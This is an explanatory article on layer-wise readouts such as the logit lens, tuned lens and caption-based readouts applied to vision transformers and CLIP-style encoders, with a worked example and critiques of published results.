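# Logit lens and layer-wise readout in vision transformers and other image models

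## What a layer-wise readout is, and which image models it is applied to

A layer-wise readout is a function that turns the state of a neural network at an intermediate layer into something a person can interpret, such as a list of class scores, a text description or a picture. Applying it to every layer shows what an observer can recover at each depth. The best-known readout, the logit lens, comes from 2020 work on language models and needs no training because it applies the model's own output layer to earlier layers. Many image models are transformers, like those language models, so the logit lens can be used directly on some of them. Others have no output layer that produces something a person could read, so researchers have to substitute something else.

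### How a vision transformer processes an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the text transformer as little as they could. The model cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. For example, ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and the learned matrix maps them to a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. These vectors, and what they become in later layers, are called patch tokens.

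The model then adds one more vector, the class token (often written CLS), which starts as the same learned constant for every image. Any information it holds about a particular image at a later layer must have come from the patch tokens. Its final state represents the whole image. Each of the 197 tokens also receives a learned position vector, because without one the transformer would treat the patches as unordered.

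The tokens now pass through 12 blocks of two steps each. In the first step, attention, every token receives a weighted sum of content from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well pairs of tokens match. This is the only place where tokens exchange information. In the second step a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps start by normalising their input (layer normalisation, LN, brings each vector to a standard mean and spread), and both add their result to what was already there:

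$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after block $\ell$. Each step adds an update to a token instead of overwriting it, so after block 12 each token equals its starting vector plus 24 updates. This running sum is called the residual stream, and in ViT-B/16 its width is 768 after every block. Any matrix that can be applied to the final state can therefore also be applied to the state after block 3, which isn't possible in networks whose width changes with depth. Whether the result means anything is an empirical question.

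The sum can be split further. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, 12 per block in ViT-B/16, and Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, write the attention step as a sum over these heads. This lets us separate out a head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the final output through the residual stream, leaving aside whatever later layers do with its contribution.

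After the last block, the model normalises the class token once more and passes it to a classification head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with one hidden layer during pre-training on large datasets, then replaced it with a single linear layer when adapting the model to a target dataset. The linear head is more convenient for readouts. It is a matrix with one row of 768 numbers per class, and each class's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the final class token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

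A vision transformer can classify images without a class token by averaging the final patch tokens and classifying the mean, which is called global average pooling. This did very badly when Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried it, but they traced the whole gap to the learning rate, and with a suitable rate the two designs performed about equally well. The choice still matters for readouts, because it determines which tokens are connected to the head during training.

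### The logit lens in language models

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post examines GPT-2, a language model that receives text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word pieces. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It uses one matrix to turn the input tokens into vectors (1,600 numbers wide in the largest version) and the transpose of that matrix to turn the final vectors into vocabulary scores. Nostalgebraist also applied this second conversion to the vectors from intermediate layers.

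Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the method a compact form. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $F_{\ell'}$ the update that layer $\ell'$ adds, and $W_U$ the output matrix. The model's real output is

$$\mathrm{LN}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

and the logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

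$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

It is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

In GPT-2, the first layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the later ones moved toward the final answer, which was often already among the top few candidates by the middle of the network. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". This pattern supports the view, which Belrose and colleagues call iterative inference, that each layer makes a small correction to a provisional prediction.

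The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a network could compute the same function while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish even though no information had been lost. The post gives two reasons why trained transformers tend not to do this. Each layer adds its update to a running sum, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinate system, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

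In one of the post's examples, a passage repeats a phrase ending in "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens only in the last few layers. The network must have carried some trace of it all along in order to copy it. So information that a readout doesn't show at a given layer may still be there in a form the output matrix doesn't pick up. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" for this reason, to present the method as one way of extracting information among others.

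Belrose and colleagues then documented two faults in the logit lens that also matter for image models. The first is drift, meaning that the same feature may be represented differently at different layers. They compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states, which describe how the entries of the vectors vary together, and found that matrices from layers further apart were less alike, often with a sharp change at the end of the network. An output matrix fitted to the last layer can therefore give wrong readings at earlier ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top output in more than half the layers was often the input token.

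The second fault is bias towards some outputs. Averaged over a large body of text, the lens gives certain vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between the two average distributions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and got 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. A word's score may therefore rise across the layers for reasons unrelated to the input text.

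Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained affine map, called a translator, before the model's output layer: $\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for drift, and the constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. Both are trained to make the result match the model's final output.

### What changes when the input is an image

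Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the method to vision transformers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* and described two differences from language models.

Many language models use the same vocabulary, and even the same matrix, for input and output. A vision transformer takes in patches of pixels and outputs classes, with a different learned matrix at each end. The class matrix can't turn an early state back into a patch, so the lens can't show the input as it does in BLOOM, where the input token is visible. An early layer that holds little more than local colour and texture still produces a ranking of class names, because the matrix can't produce anything else. The class token starts as a constant, so the ranking at the very start of its path doesn't depend on the image.

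The other difference is which tokens the output matrix is trained on. A GPT model predicts the next token at every position, so training applies the output matrix to every final state. In a standard image classifier, the head receives only one of 197 tokens, the class token after the last block. The final patch tokens go unused, because the head doesn't take them as input and no later block can attend to them. Applying the class matrix to a patch token therefore departs from training in a way that applying GPT-2's output matrix to its middle layers does not, since GPT-2's matrix was trained at every position. Vilas and colleagues accordingly treat it as an open question whether patch tokens can be read this way. Classifiers with global average pooling are the exception, because their head receives the mean of the patch tokens.

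### Four training objectives and what each one outputs

So far we have assumed that the model's output layer predicts classes, but only one of the four common ways of training a vision transformer produces such a layer.

In **supervised classification**, people label the images, and the model learns to give the right label a high probability. The standard dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images; a larger version has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. The model outputs one score for each class in a fixed list, so the logit lens works without modification. Takatsuki and colleagues consider this use technically straightforward but too narrow, because visual representations hold far more than class labels can express. For example, a layer might encode an object's position or lighting, but an ImageNet head could not show it.

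**Image-text contrast.** CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned images. For a batch of N images and their N captions, the model computes the similarity of all N × N combinations, and training raises it for the N true pairs and lowers it for the rest. The batches held 32,768 pairs. The image encoder produces a vector without named entries, which a learned linear projection maps into a space shared with the captions. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives the size of the projected vector as 512 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 768 for its ViT-L/14. The residual stream is wider (768 and 1,024 in the standard Base and Large sizes), so the projection reduces its width, and a readout has to include the projection. To name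 what an image shows, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every class of interest, encodes the sentences with the text encoder, and picks the one closest to the image. The encoded sentences serve as the rows of a class matrix (*Generative Models* (2026) describes them as static classification weights), and the user can change the list of classes at will.

**Masked autoencoding.** In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's patches and train the model to fill them in. If the image has 196 patches, the encoder receives only 49. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the encoded patches and placeholder tokens for the hidden ones, and predicts the pixel values of each patch. The training error is computed only on the hidden patches. Training uses no labels or captions, and there is no image-level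 target for a class token to predict. Users usually discard the decoder after training, which leaves the encoder with no output head. If they keep it, the decoder is the only native readout, and it outputs pixels. He and colleagues note that pixels are of a lower semantic level than the words a language model predicts.

**Self-distillation.** DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains one copy of a network (the student) to match the output of another (the teacher) on different crops of the same image. The teacher is not trained directly; its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The method centres and sharpens the teacher's output so that the two copies can't agree simply by giving the same answer for every image. A projection head on the class token produces the output, which, like a classifier's,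 is a probability distribution, by default over 65,536 entries. These entries have no names, and the paper keeps the term "class token" only for consistency with earlier work. Later uses of the model take the features from before the projection head. An observer could apply the head to earlier layers, as in the logit lens, but would get only the number of an unnamed category. Getting words out of DINO, or out of the successors listed in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) (iBOT, EsViT and DINOv2), requires outside labels or another model.

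## Supervised classifiers: applying the class head to earlier layers

A supervised vision transformer already has the final normalisation, class matrix and list of class names that the logit lens needs. Reading one token after block $b$ takes four steps.

1. Run the image through the model and save the token's state $x^b$.
2. Apply the layer normalisation that the model uses after its last block, including its learned scale and shift.
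3. Multiply the result by the class matrix $E$, and add the head's bias if it has one. This gives one logit per class.
4. Sort the classes by logit, or turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax.

After the last block, the model itself applies the final normalisation and head to the class token, so the readout there must match the model's predictions exactly. This provides a check on any implementation. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) applied the shared normalisation and head to the class token after every block of DeiT, a supervised vision transformer, and measured the accuracy at each block. The paper also identifies the method's weak point, which is that the head was trained only on the outputs of the last block.

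### A worked example

Take an invented model with three layers, states of four numbers, and three classes. The rows of its class matrix are

$$\text{cat} = (1, 0, 0, -1), \qquad \text{dog} = (0, 1, -1, 0), \qquad \text{truck} = (1, 0, 1, 1).$$

To keep the arithmetic short, the head has no bias, and the normalisation subtracts the mean of the four numbers and divides by their standard deviation, with no learned scale or shift.

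After layer 2, the class token of a cat photograph is (9, 15, 1, 7). Subtracting the mean, 8, gives (1, 7, −7, −1), and dividing by the standard deviation, 5, gives (0.2, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2). The dot product with the cat row is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The dog row gives 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, and the truck row gives 0.2 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −1.4. Dog has the highest score, so the lens returns "dog" at layer 2. The table shows the same calculation for all three layers, with and without normalisation.

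| Layer | State | Normalised state | Cat / dog / truck, normalised | Cat / dog / truck, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −6, 8, 0) | (0.2, −1.4, 1.4, −0.2) | 0.4 / −2.8 / **1.4** | 2 / −14 / **10** |
| 2 | (9, 15, 1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2) | 0.4 / **2.8** / −1.4 | 2 / 14 / **17** |
| 3 | (15, 3, −1, −13) | (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) | **2.8** / 0.4 / −0.2 | **28** / 4 / 1 |

With the normalisation, the top class goes from truck to dog to cat. Without it, the top class is still truck at layer 2, so the model appears to go straight from truck to cat. The difference comes from the mean. The truck row sums to 3 and the other two rows sum to 0, so the shared offset of 8 in the layer-2 state adds 24 to the truck score and nothing to the others.

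Dividing by the standard deviation can't change the order of the classes here, because the head has no bias and all the scores shrink by the same factor. It does change the probabilities: at layer 3, cat gets 88% from the normalised scores and practically 100% from the raw ones. A missing normalisation therefore affects a study that reports only ranks less than one that reports probabilities or compares logits across layers. In a real model, skipping normalisation also omits the learned scale and shift, which can reorder the classes.

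It is unclear whether Vilas and colleagues, whose study is the main application of the lens to image classifiers, normalise the hidden states before applying the class head. Their formula, $p_i^b = E \cdot x_i^b$, has no normalisation, but it may just be shorthand. They also write the model's real output as a softmax of $E$ times the last class-token state, although a standard vision transformer normalises that state first. The instructions published with their code don't mention normalisation either. A reader who wants to reproduce their numbers should try both versions.

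### How often patch tokens yield the right class

Vilas and colleagues measure success with a score they call class identifiability. For a given token, sort all the classes from the highest logit to the lowest and find the position of the correct class, counting from 0. Then

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

A score of 1 means the correct class ranked first. In the cat example, the score at layer 2 is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 with the normalisation and 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 without it. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on average.

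With 1,000 classes, identifiability rises long before accuracy does. *Lab Note* (2026), an unreviewed write-up that repeats the measurement on the class token of ViT-B/16, reports identifiability of about 95% at layer 5 but accuracy of only about 10%. A score of 95% corresponds to position 50 out of 1,000, so the correct class is usually near the top of the list but seldom first. A steep identifiability curve is therefore evidence only that the lens has ruled out most classes.

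The study covers seven classifiers. Three are the standard ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the 24-block ViT-L/16. A fourth, MIIL, was pre-trained on a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels, and a fifth was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Refinement adds a module that aligns the intermediate tokens with the class head, and GAP uses global average pooling instead of a class token. The study uses five randomly chosen validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet that labels which pixels belong to the object.

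For each model, the table lists the share of last-block patch tokens that rank the correct class first, the share of images with at least one such token, and the model's ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Patch tokens with correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such token (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
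| MIIL | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35 | – | – |
| Refinement | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |

Every model scores far above chance, which is 0.1% for a model with 1,000 classes, so patch tokens can be read with the class matrix. Two of the highest figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The CIFAR-100 model has only 100 classes, and the per-image results for ImageNet-S exclude it. The Refinement model had additional training for exactly the property that the lens measures.

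The middle column is higher than the accuracy in every row, and Vilas and colleagues infer that some patch tokens keep information about the right class even when the image is misclassified. That seems right, but the comparison favors the patch tokens. Accuracy is based on one prediction per image, from the class token, whereas the patch count uses the best of 49 or 196 predictions.

GAP has the smallest share of correct patch tokens, even though its head is the only one that received patch tokens during training. This is probably because the head received only their average. The loss is low when that average points to the right class, whatever the head would predict from the individual tokens.

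In all seven models, mean identifiability rose from block to block for both class tokens and patch tokens (for GAP, only patch tokens affect the output). It varied much more among patch tokens than among class tokens, partly because of the content of the image. Patches that the ImageNet-S annotations mark as part of the object reached high scores in earlier blocks than background patches did. In the deeper blocks, background patches also had high scores, although they don't depict the class.

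### Where the class information in a patch comes from

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels rarely contains enough to identify an animal, so most patch tokens must get information about the class from elsewhere. Vilas and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 by setting all attention weights between different patch tokens to zero. The share of last-block patch tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is chance level. When they cut the attention between the patch tokens and the class token instead, the share didn't change. Patch tokens therefore build up the class by exchanging information with each other, rather than by copying it from the class token.

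The drop to 0.12% may be less informative than it looks, because removing nearly all attention in every block puts the network in a condition that never occurred in training, where almost any readout might fail. The unchanged result after the other cut partly addresses this concern, since it shows that zeroing attention weights doesn't ruin the readout by itself. But that cut removes only one of the 49 tokens that a patch can otherwise attend to.

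A less disruptive experiment removes some of the patches from the input, right after the model has added the position vectors. Without the background patches, the share of object patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object patches, the share of background patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so the correct class still ranked first for more than a third of them even though the network never received the object. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class matrix encodes the typical surroundings of each class, which agrees with earlier findings that convolutional networks can classify images from the background alone. The object's outline could also contribute, because the remaining patches keep their position vectors and the missing positions still roughly trace its shape. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the outline from that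 of the surroundings.

### What attention and MLP layers add

The class matrix can also be applied to the update that a single layer writes into the residual stream. Vilas and colleagues counted how often a layer's output has a higher logit for the correct class than its input. Attention layers raised this logit more often than chance in at least some parts of every network, with larger effects on the class token, which gets information about the image only through attention. MLP layers raised it less often than chance for most of the depth, then peaked around the second-to-last block. Because this measure compares raw logits, whether Vilas and colleagues normalised matters more here than in the rankings.

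They next compared the top class in the residual stream with the top class in each update. In early blocks, the stream's top class usually matched neither that of the attention update, nor that of the MLP update, nor that of the stream before them, so the prediction was a blend. In later blocks, individual updates influenced the prediction more directly. Attention's influence peaked in the last block and the MLP's in block 11 of 12. An MLP peak before the last block makes sense for a model with a class token, because the last MLP's changes to the patch tokens go unused. In GAP, where the head does use the final patch tokens, the MLP had its greatest influence in the last block.

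The weights themselves can be read in the same way. An MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(X) = \mathrm{GELU}(X W_{\text{inp}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs. Each column of $W_{\text{inp}}$ works as a key, a pattern to compare with the token, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the value, the vector added to the token when the pattern is present. Attention layers have a similar decomposition in which a key can match other tokens as well. Values live in the residual stream, so multiplying them by $E$ gives class scores without any image. After scaling both matrices to unit-length rows, Vilas and colleagues recorded, for each class, the best-matching value in each layer. In deep blocks the matches were better than in a network with random weights, and the MLP peaks were higher than the attention peaks.

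Vilas and colleagues list some values from layer 11 in their appendix. In ViT-B/32, one promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, and another promotes three kinds of spider, the harvestman (a related arachnid) and spider web. In ViT-B/16, one promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran, which has no obvious connection to the other four. Vilas and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the layers with the best matches, so the examples show that such values exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

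The paper tests whether the network uses these values on real images. For every token, it takes the five most active keys in a layer and checks whether the correct class is among the top five classes of any of the matching values. In the early blocks, this was true of more tokens in attention layers than in MLP layers, and attention layers generally had higher peaks too. The paper interprets this to mean that MLP layers make strong class-specific updates to relatively few tokens late in the network, while attention layers make weaker updates to many tokens and start earlier. In every model except GAP, the second-to-last MLP layers scored higher on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones.

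GAP departs from the pattern throughout. Its values match individual classes poorly, and it makes little use of the key-value mechanism. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a model that averages its tokens may spread each class over many values. It is hard to say more from a single model of this kind. But changing how the head receives its input altered the results even with the same training objective, which is a reason not to assume that all vision transformers build a class in the same way.

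### Maps of patch predictions

Each patch token corresponds to a location in the image, so its top class can be drawn there. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph did this with the emoji logit lens, which came out of a collaboration with Neel Nanda. The method applies the ImageNet head to every patch token as if it were the class token, without further training, and draws an emoji for the class with the highest logit. The colour behind the emoji indicates how high that logit is.

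For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the last layer's readout showed cat emojis on the cat and toilet emojis on the toilet. Joseph calls this emergent segmentation because the model was trained only to predict one class per image. The readout showed a dog in the cat's place just before block 9 and a cat just before block 10.

Some labels were strange. The head labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and a picture of children "abaya", a kind of robe. Joseph attributes the second label partly to the lack of a better option among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These classes don't cover everything a patch can show. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could reasonably be labelled "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", but the head has no class for most of these.

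The map of cat and toilet is clean even though the image's own class ranks first in more than half of the background patches in ViT-B/32. This is probably because "toilet" is an ImageNet class. A patch of toilet has its own label to compete with "cat", whereas a patch of wall or lawn often has none and may be assigned to the main object instead. If so, the maps should be good where every region has its own class and poor around isolated objects. Joseph's post gives selected images and no segmentation score, which is not enough to test this explanation.

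Joseph made these maps with Prisma, an open-source library introduced in the same post. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a common interface to more than 75 image and video transformers, with functions for saving intermediate states, applying the logit lens, and replacing or removing components. The library also supports direct logit attribution, which applies the class head to the direct effect of one component at a time instead of to the running sum. In Joseph's demonstration, the scores for tabby cat and collie began to separate from the score for banana at the eighth layer. Replacing the class-token output of a single attention head in layer 11 switched the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie. Because this replacement is an intervention, it gives direct evidence about what the model uses, which the maps alone can't provide.

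### Why reading patches with the class head is an extrapolation

In a standard classifier, the head and the learned scale and shift of the final normalisation are trained only on the final class token. Applying them to the class token of an earlier block changes the depth, and applying them to a patch token of that block also changes the kind of token.

Class tokens and patch tokens differ. Joseph and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a combination of learned features, on the tokens of CLIP. With increasing depth, the class token used more of the available features and the patch tokens used fewer. CLIP isn't a supervised classifier, but its image encoder has the same layout as one, and the trend suggests that late patch tokens are unlike the inputs of a matrix fitted to late class tokens.

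Accurate classification also doesn't require readable patches. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) constructs a one-layer transformer for a simple problem in which every patch is a single number, and proves that its class token gives exactly the optimal classification. In this construction, attention can write into the class token with any nonzero strength, and the class probabilities stay the same. So optimal outputs don't determine the model's internal states, and a training loss on the class token can't guarantee that the patch tokens use the same coordinates as the class token.

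In trained models, the class token and patch tokens evidently share a coordinate system to a large extent, or the percentages in the table would be near zero. One plausible reason is that both pass through the same MLP weights and attention matrices in every block, so a separate coordinate system for each would take extra work. The extrapolation succeeds more often than it fails, but it provides no way to tell which readings have failed. If a patch gives "bagel", the token may contain something bagel-like, or it may be unlike any vector the matrix was trained on, and "bagel" is only the least poor match.

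### Whether the model uses what the lens shows

A readout from an early layer can be correct even if the model then ignores the information. *Lab Note* tests for this by running 128 images together, stopping at a chosen layer, shuffling the class tokens among the images, and continuing. Each image then has its own patch tokens but usually another image's class token. If the model relied on what the class token had collected so far, accuracy would fall.

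Accuracy hardly fell until the class tokens were shuffled between images in the last layers, both in the standard ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k, and in a DeiT model. So an experimenter can replace the layer 5 class token, which has a class identifiability of about 95%, with another image's token and lose almost no accuracy. *Lab Note* concludes that the model never uses the early class information. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the model doesn't need it, because the patch tokens still hold the class and late attention steps can write it into the class token again. Still, the result makes it hard to interpret a rising class-token curve as a record of the model reaching its decision, since much of the computation that leads to the answer happens in the patch tokens.

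For patch tokens, Vilas and colleagues found evidence that the model depends on what the readout measures. They applied the class matrix to the class token after each attention step and calculated how much the loss for a chosen class would drop if the class token attended more to a given patch. They summed this over all blocks to score each patch's importance. ViT-B/32 kept or improved its accuracy when up to 60% of the patches were deleted, least important first, whereas scores from trained linear probes did not significantly predict which patches mattered. An established attribution method by Chefer and colleagues did slightly better than the lens in both removal orders. With the least important patches removed first, the area under the accuracy curve was 84.54% for Chefer's method and 83.63% for the lens (higher is better). With the most important removed first, it was 39.29% for Chefer's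 method and 41.28% for the lens (lower is better).

### The order in which the top classes settle

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) used the lens to study what a transformer does in the layers after its top prediction stops changing. They define the k-th saturation layer as the layer after which the k-th ranked class no longer changes. For vision, they ran ViT-L/16 with an ImageNet head on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and read only the class token. They kept only images whose top class settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that the lower-ranked classes had layers left in which to settle.

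On average, the top class settled first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth, but the effect is modest. A strict version of Kendall's τ, which counts ties as disagreement, measures the agreement between two orders on a scale from −1 to 1. Its mean was 0.149, which means that about 57% of the pairs in an average image come in the predicted order, and it was positive for 58.94% of the images. The mean τ was higher than in any of 1,000 random shuffles, so the tendency is real, but individual images often don't follow it.

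Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the network works through a series of separate tasks, fixing one position before switching to the next. From a state in ViT-L/16, a simple classifier predicted which of five positions would be fixed next with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They also took the class-token state from one image and inserted it into the next layer while the network processed another image with the same final answer. The top class usually settled at once if the state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

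Part of this last result follows from the definition of the saturation layer, since at any earlier layer the top class still has to change at least once. The order itself also has a simpler possible explanation. The class in first place can lose its position only to a class from below, while the class in second place can be displaced from either side. Scores also tend to be closer together further down the ranking, so small updates are enough to swap classes there. A GPT-2 with random weights also showed the order, though more weakly (τ = 0.082). Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as a sign that the order is built into the architecture. It fits at least as well with some of the order coming from ranking itself, in which case the learned part would be smaller than 0.149 suggests.

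### Earlier correct answers after training on damaged images

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used the lens to compare a ViT-B/16 classifier before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three levels of severity. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Neither kind of training helped with the other kind of corruption.

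They then applied the classification head to the class token of every layer. In the earliest layers, all models gave the correct class about the same probability. In the middle-to-late layers, the copies trained on the strongest damage gave it a higher probability than the others did. They also recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest logit. On damaged images, this layer came earlier after fine-tuning, more clearly for blur than for noise, and they conclude that the fine-tuned models can identify the correct class in earlier layers.

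That average covers only images for which the model ranks the correct class first at some layer. The set of images therefore differs between models, and the average can change even if the layer stays the same for every image that both models get right. Suppose the original model gets image A right from layer 8 and image B from layer 12, for an average of 10. If the fine-tuned model still gets A right from layer 8 but never gets B right, B is excluded and the average falls to 8, which makes the correct answer seem to come earlier even though the model has only become worse.

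The selection can also hide an improvement. If the original model gets image A right at layer 8 and never gets image B right, its average is 8. A fine-tuned model that gets A right at layer 7 and B at layer 11 averages 9, which looks like a delay although both images improved. Accuracy in the study went up, so this distortion is probably the more important one, and the true shift may be larger than reported, but we can't tell from the averages. Gao and colleagues could resolve this by comparing only images that both models get right, or by plotting the share of all images that are correct at each layer.

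Taking the first correct layer also counts accidental hits. If an early layer ranks the right class first by chance and the next layer does not, the average still uses the early layer for that image. This will happen routinely for images of certain classes, because the lens favours those classes at early layers regardless of the input. The saturation layer of Lioubashevski and colleagues avoids this by requiring the top prediction to stay the same through the later layers.

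Fine-tuning may also have changed how well the head fits the earlier layers. The correct class would then appear at an earlier layer in the lens even if the layers held no more information about it than before. Another result from the study is consistent with this. With sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer, the similarity between the features of a clean image and its damaged version had nearly the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned models.

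## Contrastive image-text encoders: reading layers with text embeddings

In CLIP, the embeddings of captions take the place of the class matrix. To read an intermediate layer, we compare them with an earlier class token:

$$s_\ell(t) = \cos\big(P\,\mathrm{LN}(z^\ell_{\text{cls}}),\; M_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

Here $z^\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token after block $\ell$, $t$ is a caption and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ is its embedding. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks, the class token still has 1,024 entries after the final layer normalisation (LN). The projection $P$ then reduces it to 768 entries, the size of a caption embedding. The caption goes through the whole text encoder whichever image layer we read. As with the class head, the readout at the last block must match the model's own output.

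To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a constant and applies a softmax. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives this constant as 100, so a caption whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. Training fitted the constant to final embeddings. It may be far too large or too small at earlier layers, so the probabilities there are unreliable. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of the captions.

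### What the choice of captions does

The same image states can give quite different accuracies with different captions, so a poor score may be due to the caption. *MYOPIA* (2026) compared plain class names with one-sentence descriptions of each class, using one frozen CLIP ViT-B/32. The descriptions raised accuracy from 21.6% to 32.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but lowered it from 89.0% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.6% to 66.7% on MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes.

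The captions also determine which properties the readout can detect. If an early layer encodes colour but not object identity, it will seem to contain almost no information when tested with captions such as "a photo of a fire engine", but may do well with "a red image" and "a blue image". The user can add captions for colours, textures and parts, so the readout is not limited to the ImageNet classes, a restriction that produced "bagel" for the centre of an apple. But some caption always ranks first, even for an uninformative state, just as some ImageNet class does. A study that plots readability against depth should therefore fix its captions before looking at the layers, and ideally repeat the plot with a second wording.

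### Why scores from different layers are not on one scale

Cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector. If a block adds something unrelated to any of the captions, the vector gets longer and every cosine moves toward zero, even though the part that matches "cat" is as large as before. So a drop from 0.25 to 0.20 between two layers doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost any evidence for the cat.

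Components that are the same for every image are another problem, because they can change the cosines and the zero-shot decision. The class token starts as a constant, and blocks can add further constants, which may lie closer to some captions than to others. For example, take the captions A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) and the image vector (1, 0), whose cosines are 1 with A and 0 with B. Adding the constant (0, 2) gives (1, 2), whose cosines are 0.45 with A and 0.89 with B, so the decision changes from A to B. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) claims that a shift that doesn't depend on the image changes neither the cosines nor the decision, but this example shows that the claim isn't true in general.

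The safest way to compare layers is to use ranks or accuracy, computed separately at each layer. To compare a single caption's scores across layers, one can subtract the caption's average score over many images at the same layer and divide by the spread of those scores. This removes the constant preference for some captions, but the readout is then no longer exactly the model's own output function.

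### Encoders that pool with attention

The formula assumes that the image embedding comes from one class token. SigLIP and Perception Encoder, two later families of contrastive encoders, instead end in an attention-pooling head. This head has a learned query vector $q$, which it compares with all the final tokens $x_i$ to decide how much each one counts:

$$e = \sum_i a_i\,V x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top K x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top K x_j)}$$

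$K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and further layers may process $e$ before it reaches the caption space. The formula shows one attention head and omits a scaling factor. Applying a projection to one token would skip the pooling that produces the embedding. The equivalent of the logit lens is to pass all the tokens from block $\ell$ through the entire pooling head.

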